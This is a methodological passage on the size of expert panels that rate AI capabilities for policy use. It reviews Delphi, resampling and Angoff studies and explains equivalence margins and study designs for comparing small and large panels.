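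### Rare knowledge

Sometimes one expert knows something decisive. Suppose that 5% of the field has heard of a system that already does the task. If q is the share who know, then

P(at least one panel member knows) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of a field has a relevant piece of knowledge, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 46% chance of including someone who has it, and a panel of 33 has an 82% chance. An organiser would need 59 experts to raise the chance to 95%. The extra members matter less if the knowledge is common. When 20% of the field has it, even a panel of 12 has a 93% chance of including someone who does. When only 1% has it, both panels will probably lack anyone who does, since the chances of including such a person are 11% for the panel of 12 and 28% for the panel of 33.

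But including this person has little effect on a survey mean. Suppose she is 100% confident and everybody else rates the task at 40%. The mean is 45% for a panel of 12 with one such member and 42% for a panel of 33 with one. A larger panel is more likely to include someone like her, but each member's rating has less effect on its mean. Over many random panels, the mean averages 43% at either size, since 5% of experts say 100% and the rest say 40%. Her rating would usually have no effect on the median or the majority vote.

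The larger panel's better coverage therefore helps little unless somebody acts on it. An organiser who reads the experts' written reasons could spot the one who names a working system, check the claim and send it to the others. If a panel of 12 includes that expert and meets to discuss the task, its rating might move most of the way to 100%, so on this kind of question it could easily do better than a panel of 33 whose members don't talk to each other.

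A panel benefits from what only one expert knows if she speaks up and the others listen. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that group members often fail to share what only they know and concentrate on the knowledge they have in common. People may also contribute less as a group grows. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, 47 teams of 1 to 32 people worked on a crisis map, and members of teams made less effort overall than people who worked alone.

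### Group size and changes of opinion

Very few experiments have tested how the size of a Delphi group affects its answers. Bolger and colleagues found only two earlier ones. Boje and Murnighan (1982) compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 and found that accuracy fell slightly with size while confidence rose, but they had at most seven observations for each condition. Brockhoff (1975) tested only one group each of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and found no consistent pattern. The shortage of evidence is understandable, since Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of groups of 5 and 9 would need 840 participants.

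To get around this, they simulated the groups. They first collected yes-or-no forecasts and written reasons from 30 people. Then 252 others answered the same ten questions about upcoming events, and after each answer they saw 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 of the collected responses, as if they belonged to a group of 7 to 19. Two-thirds of these responses always disagreed with the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the same argument repeated on each side, while others saw three different ones. Everyone could then revise their answer.

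Bolger and colleagues expected larger groups to change more minds, at least up to some size. Instead, people changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, and then more often again in groups of 13 to 19. They suggest that people weigh the arguments when there are few, become overloaded when there are more, and go by how many people hold each view when there are very many, but they did not test this.

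The differences were small. Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten, even though the majority always disagreed with them. Group size had no detectable effect on accuracy, because participants switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

The participants in this test were members of the public, who read other people's answers on a screen and could only choose yes or no. Experts who rate AI from 0 to 100% can move part of the way toward another person's rating, and they may have better reasons to offer each other. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions usually change much more in real Delphi studies. But the OECD's core experts kept to their ratings, so experts won't necessarily revise more readily than the public.

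Even when discussion brings ratings closer together, it may not make them more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes an earlier study in which discussion reduced the disagreement between exam judges, but their estimates were no closer to the proportion of candidates who answered correctly. *Angoff anchor statements* cites simulations in which a second round of discussion likewise made little difference to the precision of the pass mark.

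Discussion also makes the standard error harder to calculate. Suppose 12 experts talk and the spread of their ratings falls from 15 points to 6. The formula would now give a standard error of 1.7 points, but it is valid only for independent answers, and these experts have influenced each other. Another panel of 12 might have followed a different forceful member and agreed just as closely on a rating 10 points away. It is safer to calculate the standard error from the ratings members gave before the discussion, or to run several panels and measure how much their final ratings differ.

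## What resampling and repeated panels have shown

Health researchers and exam boards have tested how much a panel's answers depend on who sits on it. Some convened several panels to judge the same cases. Others used resampling, in which a computer draws many small panels at random from a large panel's answers and compares each one with the whole. Resampling takes almost no extra work once the large survey exists, and the small panels differ from the full one only in size and in which members happened to be drawn. None of the experts in these studies rated AI, so the results apply only partly to panels that do.

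### Small panels drawn from large ones

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, resampled the first rounds of three international surveys about medical research. In two, researchers, clinicians and others rated what a clinical trial report should include. In the third, patients, carers, clinicians and researchers rated which outcomes burn-care studies should measure. The scales had 9 or 10 points. For each sample size from 20 to 500, Manyara and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, found the median rating of every item, and counted how many medians exactly matched the full panel's. The table shows the typical share of items that matched.

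| Sample size | Trials using substitute outcomes (175 people) | Social and psychological trials (333) | Burn care (553) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 160 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| 500 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 94% |

Increasing a sample from 20 to 60 people raises the average match by 14 percentage points, but adding another 100 raises it by only 6. Manyara and colleagues recommend at least 60 to 80 participants because they defined a match of 80% or more as high. That cutoff is arbitrary. With a target of 75%, 40 participants would have been enough on average, while a target of 90% would have required 200.

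Requiring a sample's median to match the full panel's exactly is a strict criterion. If the full panel's median is 8, a sample median of 7 counts as a miss, just as a median of 2 would. Many of the misses are probably small and on items that divided the panel almost evenly. Suppose 55% of a panel rate an item 8 and the other 45% rate it 7, so the median is 8. A random sample of 20 will have a median of 8 only 59% of the time, compared with 74% for a sample of 60 and 88% for a sample of 160, but no sample median can be off by more than one point. If 80% of the panel had rated the item 8, even a sample of 20 would almost always match.

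The choice of sample sizes also caused some misses. The full panels had 175, 333 and 553 members, all odd numbers, so their medians are whole numbers. The samples in the table all have an even number of members, so their medians can fall halfway between two ratings, say at 7.5, and then they can't match the full panel's median.

Even the largest samples don't match the full panel on every item, partly because the computer can pick the same person several times and leave others out. A sample about as large as the full panel matched it on 91 to 93% of the items, which gives a rough idea of how closely the full panel matches the wider group its members came from. A sample can match the panel closely and still be wrong, because it inherits any error that the panel's members share.

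Manyara and colleagues also counted how many items reached consensus under a rule common in health research. An item qualifies if at least 70% of participants rate it critical and fewer than 15% rate it unimportant, or the reverse. On average, 69% of items reached consensus in samples of 20 and 68% in samples of 500, so a small panel would usually report about as much agreement as a large one. But this count doesn't show whether the same items qualified each time. It also varied more in small samples, where the middle half of results spanned 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for samples of 500.

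The percentages in the table don't carry over to an AI study that used a scale from 0 to 100%. Such a study could not sensibly require exact matches, because group ratings of 52% and 53% would count as different. The shape of the curve should carry over, because random sampling produces gains that are large at first and shrink as the panel grows, whatever the subject. The OECD's core panel of 12 is smaller than any sample that Manyara and colleagues drew, so it falls on the steep part of that curve.

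### Rankings and levels

Some policy readers only need a ranking, such as which skills AI is closest to matching. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016) reports the resampling of a panel of 91 people who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Members could answer yes, no or not sure on each of five criteria, or leave the answer blank if they didn't know enough.

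Yoshida and colleagues compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full panel's. Samples of 15 people typically shared 12 ideas with the panel, where chance alone would give about 2. Samples of 55 shared 15, and samples of 90 shared only 16. The order of the whole list was easier to reproduce, with samples of 45 typically reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full panel, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ideas near the cutoff for the top 20 probably had almost equal scores, so small changes could move them in or out without changing the overall order much.

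Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts were enough to reproduce the priorities, though they admit that their standard of 15 shared ideas was arbitrary. For AI, this suggests that a moderately sized panel could rank a long list of tasks quite reliably. But even if the ranking is stable, the ratings could all be too high or too low. An expert who is 20 points more generous to AI on every task raises every group rating by the same amount without changing the order.

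Scores can differ a lot between parts of the same panel. The 38 scorers in low- and middle-income countries gave the ideas a median total score of 72 out of 100, while the 53 in high-income countries gave 57. The two groups shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. Two random groups of these sizes would also have disagreed on some of the top 20, and more often than a sample disagrees with the panel it came from. But Yoshida and colleagues think the difference between countries had a considerable effect, and the 15-point gap in scores supports this. Researchers and non-researchers were much closer, with medians of 62 and 64.

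An AI panel may have similar divisions, for example between university researchers and people who build commercial systems. Resampling a panel with too few industry experts will show how stable its ratings are, but every sample will have roughly the same shortage. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that experts who decline to take part may think differently from those who accept. Such a difference would be a serious limitation for the OECD, because only 18 of the 170 experienced experts it contacted finished its survey.

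### Enlarging a small panel by computer

In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), 23 experts in healthcare quality and patient safety, all with similar training, rated 54 items for importance on a four-point scale. To test whether more experts would have changed the results, Akins and colleagues used a computer to enlarge the data to 1,001 and then 2,001 entries. The means hardly changed, and they concluded that 23 experts had been enough.

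Resampling could hardly have changed the means. The computer created each new entry by drawing ratings at random from the original 23 and averaging them. Some of these averages were a little higher than the original mean and others a little lower, but the differences cancelled out over 1,000 draws, as they would have for any panel, including a badly chosen one.

For the item at the top of Akins and colleagues' results, the 23 experts' ratings had a mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.568. In the enlarged data the mean was still 3.64, but the standard deviation was only about 0.116. The researchers took such decreases as a sign that opinions had not diverged as the number of responses grew. But 0.568 divided by the square root of 23 is 0.118, so the smaller figure is just the standard error of the original panel's mean. The 95% confidence interval also shrank, from 3.39–3.88 to 3.63–3.65,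 but this only shows how accurately the computer had recalculated the mean of the same 23 people's ratings. More draws would have narrowed it further.

Resampling cannot produce an opinion that none of the 23 panel members held. If the OECD had enlarged its 12 core experts' ratings to 1,000 in this way, the mean for hard science questions would have stayed at about 56%, even though 33 other people put the figure at 45%. Manyara and Yoshida avoided this problem by drawing small samples from a larger real panel, and Yoshida and colleagues criticise Akins's method for enlarging a small panel instead.

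Akins and colleagues may still have been right that their panel was large enough. Only about 100 people in the United States met their criteria, so their panel of 23 included almost a quarter of the field. If the panel had been selected at random, the usual standard error would be about 14% too large, because the formula is meant for samples from a much larger field. The same reasoning could apply to a narrow specialty within AI, but hardly to AI researchers as a whole.

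### Separate panels judging the same cases

Resampling can't show what happens when different groups actually meet, so researchers also need to run several panels. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) is probably the closest parallel to a small AI panel. The study assembled three panels of nine experts to judge when patients should have an operation to restore blood flow to the heart, and another three to judge hysterectomies. Specialist societies nominated candidates, and the researchers selected members at random within categories, so the panels differed mainly by chance. Each panel rated the same patient scenarios from 1 to 9. Its final ratings determined whether the operation was classed as inappropriate in each scenario and, for the heart operations, also whether it was classed as necessary.

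| Judgement | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart operation inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart operation necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if panels always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. It can be low despite high agreement if one verdict is rare. If two panels each called a random 5% of scenarios inappropriate, they would agree on 90.5% of scenarios, nearly always because neither picked that one. An actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.47. If the panels instead each called half of the scenarios necessary, chance agreement would be 50%, and an actual agreement of 92% would give a kappa of 0.84.

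The heart panels had much higher raw agreement than the hysterectomy panels, but they were not really better at identifying inappropriate operations. The same could easily happen when panels judge AI. If current systems can do nearly all the tasks on a list, two panels will agree on most of them even if they disagree completely about which ones AI can't do.

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to real patients. Depending on the panel, the proportion of operations judged inappropriate varied by 100%, presumably meaning that one panel's figure was twice another's, and the proportion judged necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but should not be the only basis for deciding an individual's care. In an AI study, one panel of nine might find that AI fails at 10% of the tasks in an occupation, and another that it fails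 at 20%. The two panels would still agree on at least 70% of the tasks. Whether this is good agreement depends on whether the reader is interested in the tasks AI can do or the ones it can't.

*The Delphi technique* (Duffield, 1993) compared two panels that decided which of 168 skills a first-line nurse manager (the lowest level of management) should have. The panels agreed on whether to keep or reject 156 of the skills (93%). This is reassuring, but we also have to correct this figure for chance. If each panel had kept 90% of the skills at random, they would have agreed on about 82%.

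*An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014) compared three panels in each of six exercises to set exam pass marks. Differences between panels accounted for a large part of the total error in four exercises and were negligible in at least some of the others. Clauser and colleagues therefore regard the variability within a single panel as a lower bound on how much the result would vary if the exercise were repeated.

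A facilitator's explanation or a forceful member can move a whole panel's ratings together, and adding members to that panel won't remove the effect. Suppose experts' ratings of an AI capability have a spread of 15 points, and these panel effects typically move a group's rating by 4 points. The typical error is then 5.9 points for a panel of 12 and 4.8 for a panel of 33. Averaging two separate panels of 12 would reduce the error to 4.2 points with only 24 experts. An organiser who wants the benefits of discussion may therefore do better to hold two small meetings than to enlarge one.

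### Why the recommended sizes differ

These and similar studies recommend panels of anywhere from a handful of experts to nearly ninety. Much of the difference comes from the standards they set.

| Source | What had to be stable | Standard | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manyara and colleagues, mixed panels | Median of each item | 80% exact matches | 60–80 |
| Manyara and colleagues, one type of participant | Median of each item | 64–77% exact matches | 20–30 |
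| Yoshida and colleagues | Top 20 of 205 ideas | 15 in common | About 55 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Order of all 205 ideas | Rank correlation of 0.95 | 45 |
| Akins and colleagues | Mean of each item | Little change after enlargement by computer | 23 |
| *Insights into the Angoff method* | Pass mark in simulated exams | Little further gain in precision | About 15 |

*Insights into the Angoff method* reports 4,900 simulated panels of 5 to 80 judges. Precision improved little beyond 15 to 20 judges unless the test was short. For tests with ten questions or fewer, using up to 30 judges was worthwhile. The simulation assumed that judges' errors were independent and averaged out to zero, so it excluded any error that judges might share.

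The same article cites a study that called for at least 87 judges, drawn at random from a large pool, to be 95% sure that the pass mark would be within one question of the correct one. By the usual formula for the standard error, allowing an error of two questions would reduce the number to 22 judges, and allowing three would reduce it to 10. The same calculation for AI ratings with an expert spread of 15 points gives 9 experts for a group rating within 10 points of the field's mean, 35 for within 5 points and about 96 for within 3.

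The number of experts needed for a given precision rises with the square of the spread among them. The OECD's first numeracy panel, with a spread of 35 points, would therefore have needed more than five times as many members as a science panel to be equally precise. This supports the argument by Akins and colleagues that a panel can be smaller when its experts have similar training, although similar training also makes experts more likely to share the same errors.

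It is also hard to predict which groups will be more uniform. In the burn-care survey, Manyara and colleagues found that samples of 20 clinicians matched 66% of medians and samples of 20 patients and carers matched 68%, compared with 73% when they sampled from everyone. In the survey on social and psychological trials, samples of only men or only women each matched 70%, compared with 61% for mixed samples. But dividing the same people by age produced almost the same improvement, so it is hard to attribute this to men or women thinking alike. The recommendation of 20 to 30 people for a single type of participant mostly reflects a lower standard of agreement.

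In the simulations in *Insights into the Angoff method*, a mixture of experts and non-experts did best. The simulations assumed that experts are stricter than non-experts and that the correct answer lies between the extremes, so mixing the two groups brought the average closer to the truth. The result therefore does not necessarily support the OECD's decision to recruit graduate students. If professors rate AI correctly and students underrate it, adding students makes the group rating worse.

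The response scale also affects how stable a panel's ratings appear. A median that moves from 7 to 8 on a nine-point scale counts as a change, but not if the analyst first groups the ratings into low, medium and high. Even with these broader categories, a group rating close to a boundary can switch category when one expert changes her mind. This makes it hard to compare a 23-person panel that used a four-point scale with a 60-person panel that used a nine-point scale.

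The OECD's larger panel is fairly small by the standards of the resampling studies. It had 33 members, fewer than the 45 to 80 that Yoshida and Manyara recommend for a mixed group. Manyara's samples of 30 matched the full panel on only 73% of items, compared with 67% for samples of 20. The OECD therefore compared two panels whose results could both have changed noticeably with more members, so its finding is little evidence of how 12 experts would compare with several hundred.

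## Deciding what counts as a substantive difference

Two panels almost never give exactly the same group rating, however many experts they have, so anyone who repeats the OECD's comparison with larger panels will find some difference and must decide whether it matters. The equivalence margin is the largest difference between group ratings that is too small to matter. A substantive difference is a true difference larger than that margin. If the margin is 10 points, a true difference of 14 points is substantive, but one of 6 points is not.

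Researchers often ask only whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would be surprising if the true difference were zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had simply failed to get a significant result. But a study with too few participants can fail to get a significant result even when there is a real difference.

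This gives organisers who hope to report agreement between expert panels a bad reason to recruit very few experts. With an expert spread of 15 points, two panels of 5 would have to differ by about 22 points to reach significance, two panels of 12 by about 13, and two panels of 200 by only 3.

The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups of 15 people differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers regard any difference under 0.5 as too small to matter. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.99 points in one direction to 0.35 in the other, so a difference that matters is still possible. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.50 points, just inside the limit, so the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

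Saying that two results look similar, as the OECD did, doesn't specify how large a gap would count as a substantive difference. People who choose this margin after seeing the gap can pick one that gives the answer they want, so the organiser has to fix it before anyone sees the ratings.

### What can differ between two panels

Researchers also need to specify which quantity a margin applies to. The average rating over a whole test, though the obvious choice, can hide differences between panels on individual questions. In this invented example, two panels rate AI on eight questions.

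| Question | Small panel | Large panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | +4 |
| 2 | 85% | 62% | +23 |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| 4 | 70% | 44% | +26 |
| 5 | 55% | 58% | −3 |
| 6 | 45% | 70% | −25 |
| 7 | 40% | 34% | +6 |
| 8 | 20% | 46% | −26 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The two panels differ by more than 20 points on half of the eight questions, and they are on opposite sides of 50% on questions 4 and 6. Comparing only their averages and the number of questions they rate above 50% would miss these differences, because both panels average 60% and rate five questions above 50%. They also disagree about which questions are hardest for AI, with a rank correlation of only 0.67, which matters to a reader who wants to know which skills AI will match first.

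Some disagreement on single questions is inevitable. The panels in the table differ by 15 points on average, ignoring direction. Under the variances assumed earlier for an invented field, random panels of 12 and 33 would differ by about 9 points on a typical question, so the analyst should compare the 15 points with 9 rather than zero.

The share of tasks that a panel thinks AI can do is easier to explain to policy readers than the panel's mean confidence. The OECD used a majority vote to calculate this share for its adult skills test, partly because the result is comparable with human scores. But a share can exaggerate a small difference between panels. Suppose an analyst counts a question as solvable when its mean rating is above 50%. If one panel rates every question at 52% and another at 48%, their averages differ by only 4 percentage points, but the share of solvable questions is 100%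 for the first panel and 0% for the second.

Panels can also differ in how much their experts disagree. An average of 60% may come from experts who all say 60%, or from a panel split evenly between 20% and 100%. A ministry should probably treat these cases differently, because some experts in the split panel must be badly wrong or have understood the question differently.

Experts' stated uncertainty is different from disagreement, because a panel can be split between members who are all sure of their answers. The OECD measured it by counting the questions on which at least 20% of the ratings were uncertain. On the five-option scale, "Maybe" and "Don't know" counted as uncertain, while on the continuous scale any rating from 40 to 60% did. An expert who is 62% confident would therefore count as uncertain if she had to round to 50, but not if she could enter 62. Two panels that use different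 scales could differ on this measure even if their members held identical views.

An organiser who tests all six quantities has a good chance of finding a large difference in at least one by luck. It is better to choose one main quantity in advance, based on what the ratings are for, and report the others as secondary results.

### Ways to set the margin

The best reason to call a difference substantive is that it would change what somebody does. A simple test is whether the two panels' ratings fall on opposite sides of a cutoff or at different levels of a published scale. A single level can matter a great deal. In 2021, the OECD's experts put AI at about Level 3 on the adult literacy test, equal to or better than about 90% of adults in the participating countries. If they had put it at Level 2, the figure would have been 54%.

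But a cutoff is a poor way to measure how far apart two ratings are. A 50% cutoff separates ratings of 49 and 51% but not ratings of 51 and 99%. Moving the cutoff from 50 to 60% would make the OECD's two science panels count as differing on the medium questions instead of the hard ones, even though their ratings were closer on the medium questions.

An organiser can avoid this problem by working out the margin from an earlier set of ratings. She raises and lowers all the ratings by 5, 10 and 15 points, and counts how many decisions change each time. She then sets the margin at the largest shift whose consequences she could accept. Lakens points out that the margin can differ by direction. A ministry that worries most about being unprepared for AI might let a small panel rate AI up to 10 points higher than a large one, but only 5 points lower.

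Setting the margin as a fixed number of points is easier, and readers can readily see what it means. The number still needs a justification, and it shouldn't be finer than the response scale allows. On the OECD's five-option scale, if one expert in a panel of 12 moves their answer by one step, the mean for that question changes by about 2 points, so a margin of 1 point would make little sense for single questions.

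Narrow margins also require large panels. If experts' ratings have a spread of 15 points, Lakens's formula gives about 40 experts in each of two equal panels for a margin of 10 points, and about 155 for a margin of 5 points. These figures assume that the panels' true ratings are identical and give an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent. When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest one that can be tested with the sample researchers are able to recruit. For panels of 12 and 33, that would be about 15 points. Such a study could show that the panels differ by less than 15 points, but it would give a ministry no reason to think that a difference of 14 points is harmless.

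Another approach bases the threshold on how much two panels of the same size would be expected to differ. An organisation that relies on 12 experts already accepts that another 12 would have given a somewhat different rating. If ratings have a spread of 15 points, two random panels of 12 differ by about 5 points on average, and about one pair in twenty differs by more than 12. We could call the difference between a small and a large panel substantive only if it exceeds 12 points. But the same rule would set the threshold at 24 points for panels of three, giving the widest margin to the least precise panels.

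The expected difference is more useful for checking a margin chosen for other reasons. Suppose a ministry has decided that a difference of 5 points matters. Two random panels of 12 would differ by more than that about 41% of the time, so a panel of 12 is not precise enough for the ministry's purposes, even if its ratings match a large panel's on average.

Margins can also be expressed as years of AI progress, which may mean more to policy readers than points of confidence. The OECD's literacy measure rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021, or 5 points a year. At that rate, the 11-point gap between the science panels on hard questions equals about two years of progress. A ministry might accept a gap of that size if it updates its plans every five years, but might not if it updates them every year.

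This conversion is unreliable because the literacy measure is the share of questions that a majority of experts said AI could answer, while the science figures are mean confidence. One expert can change the majority while barely changing the mean. The OECD published averages of its literacy ratings in an online annex, and these would be a better basis for the conversion. Progress also varies by subject. On the hardest numeracy questions, the majority measure fell by 35 points over roughly the same period, so the same calculation would imply that AI had become less capable.

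Psychologists often express a margin as a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes it easier to compare studies that use different scales. For a panel of experts, this means

margin in points = chosen multiple × expert spread

If the margin is 0.5 times a panel's spread, a science panel with a spread of 15 points gets a margin of 7.5 points. The OECD's 2021 numeracy panel, with a spread of 35 points, gets 17.5. The numeracy experts disagreed so much largely because they understood the task differently, and their confusion would more than double the difference that counts as harmless. Careless ratings would widen the margin in the same way. It is better to set the margin directly in points, because a confidence scale from 0 to 100% is already meaningful.

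### Measures that change with panel size

Some measures of disagreement differ between small and large panels even when the experts come from the same field and hold the same mix of views. For example, adding an expert can widen the range between the lowest and highest average ratings but never narrow it. If experts' average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected range is about 49 points for a panel of 12 and 62 for a panel of 33. The OECD's chart of disagreement shows the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the expert averages, but only the standard deviation is suitable for comparing its two science panels.

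Rules that count dissenters can be more erratic. In the RAND/UCLA method, a medical panel rates procedures from 1 to 9, and whether the panel disagrees depends on how many members choose each end of the scale. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* lists the most widely used definitions of disagreement.

| Panel size | Members needed at each end (1–3 and 7–9) |
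|---|---|
| 8–10 | At least 3 |
| 11–13 | At least 4 |
| 14–16 | At least 5 |

Suppose that 30% of a field would rate a procedure from 1 to 3 and another 30% would rate it from 7 to 9. With the field's opinions unchanged, a random panel of 8 would meet the definition of disagreement 13% of the time, and a panel of 10 would do so 32% of the time. With 11 members the figure drops to 11%, because the rule now requires four people at each end. The table also gives no count for a panel as large as 33, so an organiser who applied it to AI ratings would have to invent one.

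The OECD's 20% threshold for uncertain ratings has a similar problem. Reaching it takes one uncertain expert in a panel of 4, three in a panel of 12 and seven in a panel of 33. If every expert had an independent 10% chance of being unsure about any question, a panel of 4 would reach the threshold on 34% of questions, a panel of 12 on 11% and a panel of 33 on 4%. Larger panels would look more certain even though their members were equally unsure. The average share of uncertain ratings is the better figure to compare, because it would be 10% for all three panels.

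Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, tested how much common measures of agreement depend on panel size. They simulated Delphi surveys with 6 to 50 experts, who rated 12 questions on a 10-point scale and moved partway toward the others' views over three rounds. The table shows five of their nine measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

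| Measure | What it describes | Largest change with panel size |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | Width of the middle half of the ratings | 0.396 |
| Clustered mode | Share of experts in the most popular group of neighbouring ratings | 0.130 |
| Mode | Share of experts who chose the most popular rating | 0.116 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.021 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of experts who gave the same rating | 0.015 |

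The interquartile range changes by about 3.6 points on the 10-point scale, enough to turn apparent consensus into apparent disagreement or the reverse. Baret and colleagues list the interquartile range among the measures the OECD project used to judge consensus. Pairwise agreement hardly changes, because the chance that two randomly chosen experts give the same rating doesn't depend on how many others are in the panel.

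Birko and colleagues report the size of these changes but not their direction. When agreement is measured by the mode, a small panel should usually seem more united, because even if everyone answers at random, at least 17% of the experts in a panel of 6 will choose the most popular rating, and often 33% will.

The exact figures probably won't apply to real experts, since the simulated ones started with random ratings. The random start presumably also explains why a measure of unanimity didn't depend on panel size, since such experts would almost never be unanimous in a panel of any size. With real experts, unanimity could depend heavily on size. If each expert independently has a 95% chance of saying yes, all members of a panel of 12 will say yes 54% of the time, compared with 18% for a panel of 33.

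An organiser can avoid most of these problems by using the standard deviation or pairwise agreement. If readers expect another measure, she can draw many random panels of 12 from the large panel and calculate the measure for each, so that she compares panels of the same size.

### A margin for one ministry

Suppose a ministry has 12 experts rate AI on 60 science questions, two for each of 30 school topics. It reviews how schools test a topic whenever the panel's mean rating for that topic reaches 60%. The ministry wants to know whether a much larger panel would give different results. The main quantity to compare is the mean rating over all 60 questions, because a panel that rates AI higher overall would trigger more reviews.

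Before recruiting anyone, the ministry shifts its previous ratings up and down and counts the topics that cross the cutoff.

| Shift in every rating | Topics added if ratings rise | Topics dropped if ratings fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |
| 10 points | 3 | 2 |
| 15 points | 7 | 6 |

The ministry's staff could manage three unnecessary reviews, and two topics could wait until the next round without much harm. Seven extra reviews would take most of their year, and leaving out six topics would defeat the purpose of the exercise. The ministry therefore sets the margin at 10 points in either direction. If the experts' spread is 15 points, two random panels of 12 would differ by more than 10 points only about one time in ten, so the margin is also realistic for a panel of that size.

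Even if the two panels' averages are equal, the staff could still end up reviewing the wrong topics. As a secondary check, the ministry will therefore count the topics that only one panel puts at 60% or above. It will accept up to three that only the small panel would send for review and up to two that only the large panel would, in line with the changes it has already judged tolerable.

The ministry records the margin, the main quantity and its reasons before the new ratings arrive. It shouldn't use the 10-point margin to decide whether the OECD's science panels agreed, because it already knew how far apart the panels were when it chose that margin.

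## Designing a comparison that isolates panel size

The ministry in the last example has 12 experts, 60 science questions and a margin of 10 points. The question "Do small and large panels differ?" can mean three things, and each needs its own study, so the ministry has to decide which one it wants to investigate before it recruits anyone else.

If the ministry plans to keep consulting the same 12 experts, it may care only about their views and not about what another dozen would have said. Their group rating is then a fixed figure, and random error comes only from the larger panel, which represents the field.

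If the ministry recruits 12 new experts for every round, it needs to know how small panels in general compare with large ones. The current 12 are then one of many panels it could have recruited, so the comparison also has to account for random error from the choice of those 12.

The ministry may instead be choosing between a dozen experts who meet and several hundred who each fill in a survey alone. The answer then also depends on how the meeting goes, which could vary from one meeting to another.

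The same ratings can be strong evidence on one of these questions and useless on another. Suppose panels of 12 and 33 experts have an expert spread of 15 points and no true difference. If the 12 are a standing panel, the ministry has a 97% chance of showing that they are within 10 points of the field. If they are a random sample of the experts who might have served, the chance falls to 26%. If they discussed their ratings first, the chance can be zero.

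### Comparing an existing panel with a survey

The cheapest design compares an existing panel with a new survey, as the OECD did in its science study. This suits a ministry that only wants to know whether its own panel is typical. If its 12 experts are 15 points more confident than the field, the ministry can replace some of them or warn its readers without knowing what caused the gap.

The design can't show that size caused the gap, because members of a standing panel differ from newcomers in other ways. The organiser can remove some of these differences by having the standing panel rate the questions again, in the same weeks and on the same form as the newcomers. She can also look for newcomers with a similar mix of seniority and subfields. But she can't remove differences that come from the panel's time with the project or from the reasons its members were chosen.

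### Resampling a large survey

A ministry with a large survey panel can draw thousands of panels of 12 from it and count how often their group ratings differ from the full panel's by more than 10 points. This shows how small panels generally behave if their members answer alone. The draws should match how the ministry actually picks panelists. If it always includes three specialists in computer vision, every draw should include three.

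The survey has to be much larger than the panels drawn from it. A panel of 12 drawn from 33 people contains over a third of them, so its mean will be too close to theirs. If individual answers have a spread of 15 points, the panel's mean would typically fall about 3.5 points from the mean of all 33, while the mean of a random panel of 12 typically falls 4.3 points from that of the whole field. With a survey of 300 people, the typical distance from the survey mean is 4.2 points, which is close enough to 4.3.

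### Assigning experts at random

Random assignment would have removed most of the confounds in the OECD's study. In this design, the organiser recruits one pool of experts and uses a computer to assign each expert at random to a small panel or the large one. Seniority, familiarity with the project and general optimism about AI then differ between the panels only by chance.

If everybody answers alone, though, random assignment adds little to resampling. An expert filling in a survey at her desk has no reason to answer differently because the organiser will later average her ratings with those of 11 people instead of 299, so the panels' means will differ only by random error. The only effect of panel size worth testing is its effect on effort. In the crisis-map experiment, members of teams made less effort than people who worked alone, and an expert who knows that she is one of 300 may likewise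 spend less time on each question than if she were one of 12. An organiser could test this by truthfully telling some respondents that they belong to a small panel and others that they belong to a large one.

Random assignment is much more useful when the small panels discuss their ratings. The organiser randomly assigns experts either to one of several small panels that meet or to a large group that answers a survey. Apart from chance, any difference in their ratings must come from the combination of small size and discussion. That is enough for a ministry choosing between these two formats, but the design can't show how much of the difference is due to size.

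A factorial design can isolate the effect of panel size because it varies size and discussion separately. The figures in this invented example are mean ratings over many panels for each combination of size and discussion.

| | Panels of 6 | Panels of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Members answer alone | 58% | 58% |
| Members discuss, then rate again | 50% | 56% |

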